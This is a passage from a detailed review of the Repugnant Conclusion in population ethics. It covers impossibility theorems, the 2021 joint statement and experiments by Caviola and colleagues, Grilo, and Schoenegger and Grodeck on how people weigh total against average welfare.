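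A simpler theorem of the same type, from Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, shows how the reasoning goes. His conditions are that adding lives worth living is never worse than adding lives worth avoiding, that sharing out the same total equally does not make things worse, that raising everyone in an equal population makes it better, and that a ranking does not jump when welfare levels change by tiny amounts. He also assumes that if one person at the neutral level joins a happy population, some gain to everyone else would be large enough to make up for it. Applied to A, the proof runs as follows:

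1. Adding one life just above zero is never worse than adding a trillion lives just below zero, and adding a trillion just above zero is never worse than adding one just below. As the levels approach zero, both comparisons must hold at zero. Adding one neutral life is therefore exactly as good as adding a trillion, or any other number.
2. Raise everyone in A to +101 and add one person at zero. If a gain of one point is enough to make up for the newcomer, the result is at least as good as A.
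3. Replace the one neutral life with 1.99 trillion of them. By step 1, the result is equally good.
4. Share the welfare equally. The total of 1.01 trillion gives each of the 2 trillion people +0.505, and this is no worse.
5. Raise everyone to +1. The result is Z, and it is better than A.

If a one-point gain is not enough at step 2, a larger gain and a larger Z will be. Anyone who follows this route has to agree that it would be wrong to prefer adding bad lives to adding good ones. That is harder to deny than the claim that adding a huge number of barely good lives improves the world, which they don't have to accept.

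In *One more axiological impossibility theorem* (2009), Arrhenius observes that all the earlier results include a condition ruling out the Repugnant Conclusion, so anyone who accepts that conclusion can keep the other conditions. But someone who accepts it by adopting the total view must also accept what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A population with 10 billion people at −100 and 3 trillion at +1 has a total of 2 trillion, so on the total view it is better than A, even though it contains as many wretched lives as A contains excellent ones.

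Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) write in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* that the theorems appear to show that our considered moral beliefs are inconsistent and that at least one of them is false. The theorems do not show which are false or how many people hold all the beliefs in question. Only asking people could establish how many do.

### Adding the people to an existing world

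What a proof establishes also depends on how it formalizes the Repugnant Conclusion. Most formal versions compare A and Z as if nobody else ever existed. Spears and Budolfson object that every real decision leaves some people unaffected, at least those who have already died. Their unrestricted version says that for any number of people at any high level of wellbeing, and for any low positive level, there is some number of people at the low level and some background population such that adding the low-level people to the background is better than adding the high-level people.

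The average view avoids the usual version but implies this one. Suppose 10 trillion people already exist at +0.1. Adding A raises the average to about 0.20, while adding Z raises it to 0.25, so the average view ranks adding Z above adding A. Spears and Budolfson give a smaller example in which the average view gives the more repugnant answer and the total view does not. Ten people exist at −10, and we can add either ten people at +9 or 10,000 people at one-millionth of a point each. Adding the ten raises the average to −0.5, but adding the 10,000 raises it to about −0.01. On the total view, adding the ten is far better, since they add 90 points and the 10,000 add a hundredth of a point.

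Tarsney and Thomas call the same phenomenon Repugnant Addition and explain why it happens. When the background population is very large, newcomers move the average only slightly, up if their welfare is above it and down if it is below. The average view then ranks additions in the same way as a critical-level view whose critical level is the background average. With a background at +0.1, each person in A counts for 99.9 and each person in Z for 0.9, and Z ranks higher because it has so many more people. By their formula, the ranking switches once the background exceeds about 2.5 trillion people. With a background at +50, adding the people in Z would lower the average, so A would be better however large the background was.

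When the background population is miserable, the average view can even rank adding lives that are worse than nothing above adding good lives. If a trillion people exist at −10, adding 10 billion people at +100 raises the average to about −8.9, whereas adding 200 billion people at −1 raises it to −8.5. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is much larger than the present human population, and they find an average near zero plausible if it consists mainly of wild animals.

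Spears and Budolfson prove that a wide range of theories imply the unrestricted version and a very repugnant form of it. These theories include the total view, the average view and variable-value views, which resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, find that variable-value views imply repugnant conclusions on plausible assumptions about the size and welfare of the world's population over time. The first proof does not cover critical-level views with a positive critical level, so Spears and Budolfson broaden the conclusion again to include tiny gains to people who already exist. Since every theory they know of in the economics literature implies some repugnant conclusion, they infer that repugnance gives no reason to prefer one theory to another.

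The inference depends on whether the background matters. Spears and Budolfson consider it irrelevant to whether choosing barely good lives over wonderful ones is repugnant. But on the average view, the background can determine which addition is better, so including it changes the substance of the question. A reader in an online discussion, *Spears and Budolfson, Repugnant conclusions*, noted that the average view still prefers the small, happy population in the original comparison. Sakamoto doubts that the unrestricted version is necessarily counterintuitive. He may be right about some cases, since someone who finds Z repugnant as a whole world might not object to adding the same people to a world that already contains trillions of others. How people react to the new comparison is an empirical question that the proof cannot settle.

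### Avoiding both conclusions, at a price

Sakamoto also constructs rankings that avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion in their usual forms. One of them gives each population a score with two parts. The first part rises with total welfare but never exceeds a fixed ceiling. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, which for n people is the nth root of the product of their welfare levels. If anyone's welfare is at or below zero, the second part is zero.

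Suppose the ceiling is 10. Everyone in A is at +100, so the geometric mean is 100 and A scores at least 100. Z scores less than 11 whatever its size, so A is better. Adding good lives is also never worse than adding bad ones, since a bad life lowers the total and reduces the second part of the score to zero.

If one person at the neutral level is added to A, the geometric mean falls to zero and the score drops below 10. No improvement in the other 10 billion lives can make up for this, because the first part of the score has a ceiling. Z has a higher total than the enlarged A and a geometric mean of 1, so it is now better. Sakamoto imagines a galactic utopia of trillions of happy people that a single neutral life would ruin in this way, and he calls such results unacceptable. In another of his rankings, adding one person just below zero outweighs any gain to the happy people.

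Slightly stronger versions of the two requirements bring back the impossibility. The first is that there should be no fixed level of welfare for which, given any population, enough people just above that level would be better. The critical-level view fails this requirement, as we saw when a little more than 950 billion people at +6 came out better than A. The second is that adding a better group to a population should never be worse than adding a worse group. Sakamoto proves that no ranking meets both requirements if it also favours equality, counts every gain as an improvement when nobody loses, does not jump when welfare changes slightly, and has a critical level for at least one population. How much this matters depends, as before, on how good a life just above the critical level is.

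### The 2021 joint statement

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers argued that the field pays the Repugnant Conclusion too much attention. They agree that a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the conclusion, that the impossibility results are no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that other properties of a theory matter and may be decisive. They do not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they take no position on whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable.

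The signatories agree for different reasons, and some reject the reasons that others give. Some distrust the intuition against the conclusion. Some read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the conclusion. Others point out that populations as large as Z may never be possible, so theories that differ about Z may still have the same implications for every real policy. Another argument is that a "life worth living" may have no clear meaning, in which case nobody can evaluate the conclusion. These reasons do not form a single argument, since the conclusion cannot be both true and meaningless.

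Parfit (2016) had already denied that the difficulty of imagining very large numbers explains the intuition. Some readers complained instead that the statement reported opinions more than it argued for them, and that it pressured other philosophers to agree. Nobody had surveyed the field, so an equally eminent group might have signed the opposite statement. Defenders replied that the arguments had been in print for years without changing the direction of research, and that researchers should ask whether their field's effort is well spent.

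The complaint about authority is reasonable, but it does not affect the logical point. If every theory must violate some attractive condition, nobody can require a theory to meet them all, and anyone who requires it to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion must argue that this condition is more secure than the rest. A philosopher who is certain that A is better than Z may think she has such an argument. She can accept the statement and still count the conclusion heavily against a theory.

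### How confident people are in the premises

The stepwise argument shows an inconsistency in someone's beliefs only if they accept its premises and reject its conclusion. In *Confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion*, Grilo (2022) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, how likely each claim was to be true.

| Claim | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
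| Dominance addition | 14 | 85.5% | 71.6% |
| Non-anti-egalitarianism | 14 | 90% | 76.6% |
| Transitivity | 14 | 98% | 87% |
| Repugnant Conclusion | 6 | 27.5% | 37.5% |

At first sight, these people were inconsistent. The premises entail the conclusion, so to be consistent, someone who gave the median answer for all three premises would have to consider the conclusion at least 73.5 per cent likely (100 minus her doubts about the premises, which were 14.5, 10 and 2 points).

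But Grilo added the question about the conclusion late, and only six people answered it. For each of the six, he multiplied the probabilities they gave to the premises. The products had a median of 27.5 per cent and a mean of 36.7 per cent, almost the same as their answers about the conclusion. He tentatively concluded that the answers were consistent. On this evidence, the six doubted the conclusion because they doubted at least one premise.

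The medians could match even if individual respondents were inconsistent, and multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the premises are independent. The respondents were also volunteers from a forum where population ethics is a familiar topic. There were only six of them, and their answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent for every claim, so a single changed answer could have moved the median a long way. Some may not have known the technical terms. Grilo defined them in the post introducing the survey, but one reader of the results, who had read a dozen explanations of the Repugnant Conclusion, still asked what "dominance addition" and "non-anti-egalitarianism" meant.

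## Choosing between two populations: controlled experiments

Unlike Grilo's survey, a controlled experiment randomly assigns people to different versions of a question. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the version they read made the difference. The three experiments closest to Parfit's choice are 3a, 3b and 3c by Caviola and colleagues. The researchers registered their main predictions in advance, recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk and paid them 45 cents each.

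All three experiments used the same basic task. Participants imagined two civilisations, only one of which could exist, and marked their answer on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint. The researchers stipulated that neither civilisation would run short of resources, damage its environment or become overpopulated, and that each had several Earth-like planets, to rule out practical concerns. They excluded anyone who rejected these assumptions or failed a check question.

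### Ten times as many happy people

Study 3a kept happiness fixed and varied only the number of people. Of the 789 participants, 402 read about civilisations in which everyone was equally happy, with lives "filled with bliss and joy", and the other 387 read about civilisations in which everyone was equally unhappy. Each participant made three comparisons in random order, each between one civilisation and another with ten times as many people. Both groups then made the same comparisons for people whose lives were exactly neutral. In the table, 1 means a strong preference for the smaller civilisation and 7 a strong preference for the larger.

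| Lives | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

On the total view, the larger happy civilisation is always better, and its advantage grows with the number of extra people, from 9,000 in the first column to 9 billion in the last. Variable-value views also favour the larger one, though by less as the populations grow. On the average view, the two are equally good. None of these views implies that the smaller happy civilisation is better, but participants preferred it on average once the numbers reached billions. The preference was slight, since the mean of 3.71 is only 0.14 standard deviations below the midpoint.

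Ratings in the neutral row fall by 1.17 points from left to right, although on the total view they should all be 4, because neutral lives add nothing. Ratings in the happy row fall by 1.41 points, so most of that decline seems to have little to do with happiness. Subtracting the neutral ratings from the happy ones leaves a preference for more happy people at every size, though it shrinks from 0.47 to 0.23. This correction is rough because the neutral ratings come from both groups.

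Participants also seemed to have views on how large a civilisation should be. When asked for the ideal size, they gave a median of 1.5 million for the happy civilisation and 100 for the unhappy one. On the total view, the ideal number of unhappy people is zero. Caviola and colleagues suggest that some participants may value humanity's continued existence for its own sake.

They also conclude that participants did not strictly follow the average view, since participants generally preferred more happy people and fewer unhappy people. But the scenario did not specify whether other people existed. Someone who imagined a blissful civilisation alongside present-day humanity could hold the average view and still prefer a larger blissful civilisation, because it would raise the overall average by more. So the result counts against the average view only for participants who imagined that nobody else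 existed.

Study 3a doesn't show that anyone's judgement is unstable. The three comparisons involve different numbers of people, which is a substantive difference, and a consistent theory could include an ideal population size.

### Equal totals, different averages

Study 3b had 825 participants and used a happiness scale from −100 to +100, where 0 was neutral, +1 was very mild happiness and +100 was the best bliss imaginable. One group chose between a civilisation of 4,000 people at +60 and one of 6,000 people at +40. Total happiness is 240,000 in both, so neither is better on the total view. Participants clearly preferred the smaller, happier civilisation. Their mean rating across three such comparisons was 2.28, which is 1.21 standard deviations below the midpoint.

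A second group made the same comparisons with unhappy people. They preferred 6,000 people at −40 to 4,000 at −60, about as strongly.

The average view fits both results, but a critical-level view fits only the result for happy people. With a critical level of 5, the 4,000 happy people have a value of 220,000 and the 6,000 have 210,000, so the smaller group is better. The 4,000 unhappy people have a value of −260,000 and the 6,000 have −270,000, so the smaller group is again better, but participants preferred the larger. Any positive critical level gives the same ranking when totals are equal, because the level is subtracted once for each person.

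The researchers then checked whether participants understood averages and totals. 80 per cent could say which civilisation had the better average, but only 47 per cent saw that the totals were equal. Only 35 per cent in the happy group and about a quarter in the unhappy group could work out a total. A common mistake was to give one person's level as the total, which gave totals of 60 and 40. Anyone who made this mistake would have thought that the smaller happy civilisation also had the greater total, so their preference for it could have been based on the average or the total.

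The clearest evidence therefore comes from participants who answered all these questions correctly, at most about 150 of the 427 people in the happy group. Caviola and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed only the participants who answered correctly. But the questions came after the main task, so even these participants may not have had the totals in mind when they chose.

### Gut answers and considered answers

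In Study 3c, participants had to choose between a better total and a better average. Of the 461 participants, 213 compared 1,000 people at +100 with larger happy populations, which had a greater total but a lower average. The other 248 compared 1,000 people at −100 with larger unhappy populations, which had a better average but more suffering in total. Before choosing, some participants in each group were told to respond quickly and follow their "first gut reaction". The others were told to think "long and hard" and not follow that reaction blindly, though they might end up agreeing with it. The populations and descriptions were the same under both instructions, so a difference between gut and reflective answers would be an elicitation effect.

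The table gives the mean ratings for happy populations on a scale from 1 (the population of 1,000 people at +100 is definitely better) to 7 (the larger population is definitely better).

| Larger population | Its total compared with the smaller population's | Gut | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at +90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at +70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at +50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
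| 1 million at +50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at +50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

When the larger population was at +70, participants who answered intuitively leaned on average towards the smaller population, while those who reflected leaned very slightly towards the larger. At +50, both groups leaned towards the smaller population, even when the larger one had a billion people.

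Across all five comparisons, reflection moved answers towards the population with the better total. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large (p = .007), but the effect was small. The instruction to reflect accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in answers once the other factors were set aside (partial eta squared = 0.02). Study 3d, on adding people to a population, found an effect of the same size.

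The paper does not test the change at +70 separately, but we can estimate its uncertainty. If about half of the 213 people who judged happy populations received each instruction, each mean has a standard error of about 0.2. The gut mean of 3.51 is then more than two standard errors below the midpoint, while the reflective mean of 4.21 is only about one above it. So the evidence that reflection removed the lean towards the smaller population is stronger than the evidence that it produced a lean towards the larger one.

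A mean near 4 may not describe a typical participant. Caviola and colleagues write that participants were roughly indifferent between 1,000 people at +100 and 100,000 at +70. But the standard deviations for that comparison were 2.08 and 2.17, slightly above the 2 that would result if answers were spread evenly over all seven options. Many participants must have had a definite preference, some for each population.

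Rating scales can also mislead when different groups use them. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026) reports that ratings can make a prank look as immoral as a war crime, and that this absurd result disappears when people judge each act against an explicit benchmark. In Study 3c, people who reflected might have become more cautious and moved towards the middle of the scale. That would explain the results at +50 and +70, but not at +90, where the reflective mean was further from the midpoint than the gut mean.

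It's harder to rule out that the instruction itself suggested an answer. Telling people not to follow their first reaction blindly may hint that it is wrong, even though the instruction also allowed them to keep it. The results also differed by gender. With happy and unhappy populations combined, women averaged 3.52 when answering from the gut and 3.99 after reflection, while men averaged 4.23 and 3.93. If this difference is real, reflection did not push everyone towards the total view. But the difference was unexpected, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

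The size of the larger population mattered more when the populations were unhappy. The researchers reversed the ratings for unhappy populations so that high numbers still favoured the population with the better total, here the 1,000 people at −100. As the population at −50 grew from 100,000 to a billion, the reflective mean rose from 3.19 to 4.22. With happy populations at +50, the same increase raised it only from 3.28 to 3.55.

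### What participants thought level 0 meant

At the end of Study 3c, participants had to say how someone on level 0 would feel. The correct answer was "neither good nor bad", the phrase they had read in the introduction to the scale. Of the 622 people recruited, 159 answered incorrectly: 96 thought that someone on level 0 would be extremely unhappy, 46 extremely happy and 17 mildly happy. The researchers excluded all 159 from the main analysis and found the same pattern when they included them.

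The task may have encouraged these mistakes. Participants judged either happy populations or unhappy ones, so their comparisons showed only positive or only negative numbers. Someone comparing +100 with +50 could take 0 for the bottom of the scale, and someone comparing −100 with −50 could take it for the top. This is a guess, because the paper's count does not separate the two groups.

Such a misunderstanding would badly distort answers to any question about lives just above zero. Someone who thinks level 0 means extreme unhappiness would take an enormous population at +1 to be mostly miserable, so her preference for a small population at +100 is no evidence against the total view. About 15 per cent of the people recruited made this mistake. Those who thought level 0 was a happy state might make the opposite mistake and accept a population at +1 too readily.

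Excluding people who fail the check removes the clearest misunderstandings, but a participant can know that level 0 feels neither good nor bad and still misjudge what life at +1 is like. Ryberg (2004), in *The repugnant conclusion and worthwhile living*, argues that ordinary privileged lives are not far above neutral, and that we overrate them because of selective memory, an evolved drive to stay alive, and preferences that adapt to our circumstances. If he is right, many participants would imagine life at +1 as much worse than their own, even though the difference is small.

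The scale may even have affected the results at +50. A participant might treat the levels as marks out of 100, with 0 as the worst life, 50 as a neutral life and 100 as the best. On the total view, a billion neutral lives have a total value of zero. Someone who held that view but read the scale this way would choose the larger population at +90 and +70 and the smaller one at +50, however many people were at +50. The actual means are fairly close to this pattern, except that opinion was divided at +70.

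Caviola and colleagues instead think that people require some minimum average level, apparently above 50, and that no total can make up for falling short of it. They excluded everyone who said that level 0 was extreme unhappiness, which makes the misreading less likely. But someone who can define the scale correctly when asked may still treat +50 as a halfway score when comparing two numbers. Asking participants what kind of life they imagined at +50 would help decide between the two explanations.

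### Why the average has so much influence

The question in Study 3c gave the averages, but participants had to multiply to find the totals. People in a hurry may have compared only +100 with +50. This explanation fits the effect of the gut instruction and the difficulty that Study 3b participants had with totals. But Study 3b participants who could work out the totals still preferred the better average. Caviola and colleagues did not vary how easy the totals were to find, and say that people might focus on totals if those were easier to see. An experiment that printed both figures beside each population would test this.

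Even when people know the total happiness, it is also harder to evaluate than a happiness level. A level of +90 is obviously high because the scale stops at +100, but people have no such scale for judging whether a total of 9 million is high or low. Psychologists call the ease of judging a value its evaluability. The results for happy populations fit this idea well. Lowering the larger population's happiness level from +90 to +50 reduced its mean rating by about two points, while making it ten thousand times larger at +50 raised its rating by less than 0.3.

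Caviola and colleagues also suggest a link with proportion dominance, the tendency to care more about the share of people helped than the number. They cite an experiment by Bartels (2006) in which participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. But everyone in each of the happy populations in Study 3c was happy, so the share of happy people did not vary. For proportion dominance to apply, participants would have to treat +90 as 90 per cent of the best possible life, which is a different kind of proportion. Both tendencies weaken when people reflect, but this is only modest evidence of a common cause, since reflection might weaken many quick rules of thumb.

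Scope insensitivity, the tendency to neglect the size of a problem, would make people undervalue larger populations. For example, people were willing to pay about the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. This could explain why participants in Study 3a cared less about a tenfold increase in happy people when the numbers were huge. It does not explain why they came to prefer the smaller happy population, or why their preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger as the numbers rose. Insensitivity to numbers would have moved both preferences towards the midpoint.

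Evidence about birds may also have little bearing on choices between quality and quantity. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* points out that studies of scope neglect usually vary how many beings suffer the same harm. It is plausible that helping more of them matters more, but that does not settle whether many mild harms can outweigh an extreme one. The organisation has a stake in this, since it is defending the view that some suffering is too severe for any amount of mild discomfort to outweigh, but the distinction is still useful here. Study 3a resembles the bird study, because everyone in the populations compared was equally happy, but in Study 3c participants also had to trade happiness against numbers. Mogensen, who doubts that scope insensitivity discredits intuitions about the Repugnant Conclusion, co-authored these experiments.

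Another possibility is that people replace a hard question about a population with an easier one about a single life. If they asked only whether they would rather live at +100 or +50, they would ignore the number of people. But numbers did affect answers in Study 3a, where everyone was equally happy. At most, then, people may ask the single-life question when happiness levels differ.

Worries about crowding are the most obvious reason to prefer smaller populations. The researchers tried to exclude these worries, but 38 participants in Study 3a later said they had not assumed away problems with resources, the environment or overpopulation. The researchers removed these people, but several participants still mentioned overcrowding in their comments. Crowding could explain why people preferred 1 billion happy people to 10 billion, and the decline for neutral populations also suggests this explanation.

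Concern about overcrowding cannot explain much of Study 3b. Participants preferred the smaller happy civilisation about as strongly when the choice was between 4,000 and 6,000 people (a mean of 2.35) as when it was between 4 billion and 6 billion (2.25). In Study 3c, many people chose 1,000 people over 100,000 at +50, though 100,000 people would hardly crowd even one planet.

### Lives at +1

Caviola and colleagues say they did not directly test the Repugnant Conclusion. None of the three studies included a population at +1. The lowest positive level in Study 3c was +50, halfway between neutral and the greatest bliss imaginable, and its largest population was a billion. They infer that people would probably prefer a smaller population at +100 to an extremely large one at +1, even if the larger one had more total happiness.

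Part of this inference is secure. A billion people would all be better off at +50 than at +1, so the population at +50 is clearly better. Anyone who prefers 1,000 people at +100 to the billion at +50 must, by transitivity, also prefer them to a billion at +1. That judgement already conflicts with the total view, because a billion people at +1 have ten thousand times the total welfare of the 1,000. Not everyone shares that judgement, however, and even the gut answers varied widely around their mean of 2.91.

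The Repugnant Conclusion says that *some* number of lives at +1 would be enough, and that number may be far more than a billion. For happy populations, going from a million people at +50 to a billion made no statistically clear difference. The reflective mean rose slightly, by 0.27 points between 100,000 people and a billion. At that rate it would reach the midpoint at roughly 5 quadrillion people. The rise may be partly noise, and nobody knows whether it would continue, so this is not an estimate of what people believe. But it shows how little we can infer about populations of unlimited size from answers about a billion people. It would be more direct to ask participants whether any number of lives at +1 would be enough.

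Searches have found no experiment from 2023 to 2026 that puts this question to participants. Reinstein, who wrote about a published evaluation of the paper, also found no follow-up among later citations. In the closest recent experiment, *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, Allanson and Robson (2024) estimated preferences from how participants allocated resources. In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff ran three experiments with 383 participants on the related question of whether many people's smaller claims can together outweigh one person's greater claim. They found widespread support for the intuitions behind partial aggregation, the view that smaller claims can together outweigh a greater one only if they are not too small by comparison. This resembles the pattern in Study 3c, where the number of people seemed to count for more at +90 than at +50. But claims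 to help belong to people who already exist, whereas participants in Study 3c were choosing which people would exist.

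## Asking about a principle or about a case: controlled experiments

The stepwise argument from A to Z depends on general claims, such as Ng's condition that adding lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make a population worse. People might accept that claim as a general statement but reject it when comparing two populations it covers. In Study 3d, Caviola and colleagues asked the same participants both kinds of question.

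### Adding less happy people

The researchers recruited 613 Americans through Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 482. They told everyone that a life above level 0 is worth living and a life below it is not. They excluded 16 people who rejected the first half of that statement, 67 who rejected the second, and 68 who failed an attention check (some people fell into more than one group). The pattern of results was the same with everyone included.

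Of the remaining participants, 237 compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at +100 with one of 2,000 people, half at +100 and half at +10, +50 or +90. The other 245 made the same comparisons with the signs reversed. As in Study 3c, some participants were told to answer from the gut and others to reflect. In the table, a mean below 4 indicates a preference for the population with the better average, and a mean above 4 indicates a preference for the one with the better total.

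| Level of the extra 1,000 people | Average with them | Total with them | Gut | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 55 | 110,000 | 2.71 | 3.39 |
| +50 | 75 | 150,000 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| +90 | 95 | 190,000 | 4.17 | 4.48 |
| −10 | −55 | −110,000 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| −50 | −75 | −150,000 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| −90 | −95 | −190,000 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

On the total view, the extra people always make the happy civilisation better and the unhappy one worse. Participants mostly leaned towards the opposite judgements. The clearest exception was the happy comparison at +90, where those who reflected preferred the larger population. In the last row, participants on average preferred adding 1,000 people at −90, close to the worst suffering imaginable, because the others were at −100.

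Few people followed either view strictly. When the extra people were at +10 or −10, 40 per cent of participants gave the strongest possible answer in favour of the better average, and 7 per cent gave the strongest in favour of the better total. At +90 or −90, the shares were 17 and 16 per cent.

Some of the explanations for Study 3c work less well here. Participants could no longer compare two printed averages. They had to work out the mixed population's average themselves, and Caviola and colleagues accept that this may have been no easier than finding the total. Proportion dominance fits better than before, because the same number of people are at −100 in both civilisations, but they make up all of the smaller unhappy one and only half of the larger one.

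A dislike of inequality could explain the happy comparisons. The researchers asked participants to assume that inequality caused no problems because the two groups lived too far apart ever to meet, but someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself could still object to it. The larger happy civilisation was very unequal when the extra people were at +10 and almost equal when they were at +90, and it became more popular as the gap closed. In the unhappy comparisons, participants instead favoured the larger civilisation most strongly when it was most unequal, with the extra people at −10.

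A high critical level has the same strengths and weaknesses. With a critical level of 60, adding people at +10 or +50 makes a population worse and adding people at +90 makes it better, roughly as participants judged. But any positive critical level implies that adding people at −90 makes a population much worse. Of the theories considered so far, only the average view ranks the larger unhappy civilisation higher.

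Reflection again moved answers towards the better total. Averaged over the three comparisons, ratings rose from 3.33 to 3.91 for happy populations and from 2.73 to 3.03 for unhappy ones. When the two changes were tested separately, only the one for happy populations was statistically significant (p = .04, against p = .51 for unhappy populations). But the difference between the two changes was well within what chance could produce, so these results don't show that reflection matters only for happy populations.

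### The same question in general terms

After the comparisons, participants answered a question without numbers. Those who had judged happy populations rated how good or bad it is for new people with lives worth living to come into existence if they are less happy than the population's current average. Their mean rating was 4.85 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). Those who had judged unhappy populations answered the corresponding question about new people who are less unhappy than the average, and their mean rating was 3.31, below the midpoint of 4. Both groups therefore agreed with the total view when asked the general question, but leaned towards the average view in most of the comparisons.

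The mean answers to the general question and to the cases were opposite, but different people could have produced each result, so Caviola and colleagues counted those who gave both answers. In the happy group, 27 per cent (roughly 64 people) favoured the total view on the general question but the average view across the three cases combined. In the unhappy group, 35 per cent (roughly 86 people) did. Together they made up a little under a third of the whole sample.

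These figures bear on a wider dispute about why philosophical puzzles are confusing. Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, argues against the obvious explanation that different people have different intuitions. In Study 3d, a good deal of the conflict was within individuals. People who leaned further towards the total view in the cases also tended to do so on the general question, but the correlation was weak (0.31 in the happy group and 0.18 in the unhappy group).

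### Whether the two questions are equivalent

Caviola and colleagues point out that the questions differ in more than how general they are. The general question is about adding people to an existing population, whereas the cases are about two separate civilisations, only one of which can come into existence. The researchers describe the larger civilisation as the same 1,000 people plus 1,000 more, but in their sample wording participants read only that 1,000 of its members are at +100. A participant could therefore have imagined two populations with no members in common.

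None of this matters on the total view or the average view, since both depend only on how many people there are and how well off they are. It does matter to someone who gives extra weight to people who already exist, because the general question includes such people, and the newcomers take nothing from them, while the cases include none. A participant who held this view could consistently answer the two questions differently.

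The researchers suggest a similar psychological explanation. Someone comparing two whole civilisations may form an overall impression of each, and such impressions are sensitive to average welfare. Someone answering the general question has no particular population in mind and may think only about the newcomers, whose lives are good. Reflection might work in the same way, by leading people to pick out what differs between the two civilisations. This is a guess, but if it is right, people's judgements would favour the total view more if the researchers described the cases as additions, for example by asking whether a world of 1,000 people at +100 would be better if another 1,000 at +10 existed as well.

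The wording of the general question allows another explanation. Participants were asked how good or bad it is "for new happy people" to come into existence, and they might have considered whether existing is good for those people. Someone who holds the average view can say that it is and still think that adding them makes the population as a whole worse. Likewise, she can say that existing at −90 is bad for the person at that level and still rank the larger unhappy civilisation higher. If many participants read the question this way, even the 35 per cent may have been consistent.

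In the happy group, the general question covers newcomers anywhere above 0 and below the average. People often accept a general statement because it holds in typical cases, as when they agree that birds fly. Someone with a critical level of 60 might have been thinking of newcomers at +90 when she called their existence good. She could then object strongly to the people at +10 and +50, and her average over the three cases would put her among the 27 per cent. This explanation is weak for the unhappy group, where participants favoured the larger civilisation at every level. The unhappy group is therefore better evidence of a real conflict, if its members took the general question to be about the population as a whole.

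The general question also always came last. Participants may have answered it differently because three extreme cases had just made them think about what adding people involves. Randomising the order would separate this effect from the effect of generality. Reinstein calls the research a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be confident about what people in general think. These two changes to Study 3d would be inexpensive.

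### Showing people the conflict

Participants in Study 3d never learned that their answers might conflict. Philosophers who notice such a conflict in their own views usually try to remove it by reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of relevant argument and theory. In the narrow form of the method, they adjust only general principles and judgements about cases until the two agree. They can revise either one, and the method does not specify in advance which it should be.

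Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Concrete Over Abstract*, observed what people do when they are left to decide. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their chapter gives the number of participants as 543, while an earlier description of the project, *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour* (2022), gives 600. The procedure had three stages:

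1. Participants endorsed as many or as few principles of population ethics as they liked.
2. They judged specific cases, some of which could conflict with those principles.
3. When a conflict arose, they could revoke the principle, revise their judgement of the case, or carry on with the conflict unresolved.

Participants were significantly more likely to revoke a principle than to change their judgement of a case. Some wanted to stay consistent with the principles they had endorsed, but participants generally gave more weight to the cases. Gaitán, Aguiar and Viciana (2024), in *The Experimental Turn in Moral and Political Philosophy*, note that researchers have only recently begun to study reflective equilibrium in the laboratory, so there is little to compare this result with.

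The closest parallel comes from an experiment by Andersson, Lambrecht and Miettinen on principles of social choice, which are rules for ranking outcomes that affect several people. Most participants who could resolve a conflict between a principle and their own choices abandoned the principle. A principle about efficient transfers was an exception, and kept significantly more supporters than the others. So in population ethics, how often people give up a principle rather than change their choices may depend on which principles researchers offer.

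Participants had a good reason to drop the principle, since one clear counterexample refutes it, whereas a judgement about a single case commits a person to much less. But the design may also have favoured this response. Revoking one principle can remove conflicts with several cases at once. Schoenegger and Grodeck's three choices also did not let participants qualify a principle, as philosophers often do when they find a counterexample, for instance by restricting "adding happy people is good" to people above a certain level of wellbeing. Some of those who revoked a principle may therefore have wanted only to amend it.

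People's attachment to their judgements about cases does not make those judgements trustworthy either. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* defends a modestly public version of reflective equilibrium, in which ordinary people's opinions enter as judgements about cases and not as principles. Schoenegger and Grodeck's result suggests that many people would endorse using their own opinions this way. Yet a philosopher who started from the answers to Study 3d would have to accommodate the judgement that adding another thousand people at −90 improves a world of people at −100. The same people's general answer seems much more reasonable.

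### Where reflection leads

In Study 3d, thinking longer moved judgements about cases towards the total view, and so towards what participants said in general. In Schoenegger and Grodeck's experiment, people who saw a conflict between their judgement about the case and their general claim tended to keep the judgement and give up the claim. These results are compatible because the tasks differed. Participants in Study 3d thought harder about a comparison without being told that it conflicted with anything, while those in Schoenegger and Grodeck's experiment had to decide between two commitments they had already made.

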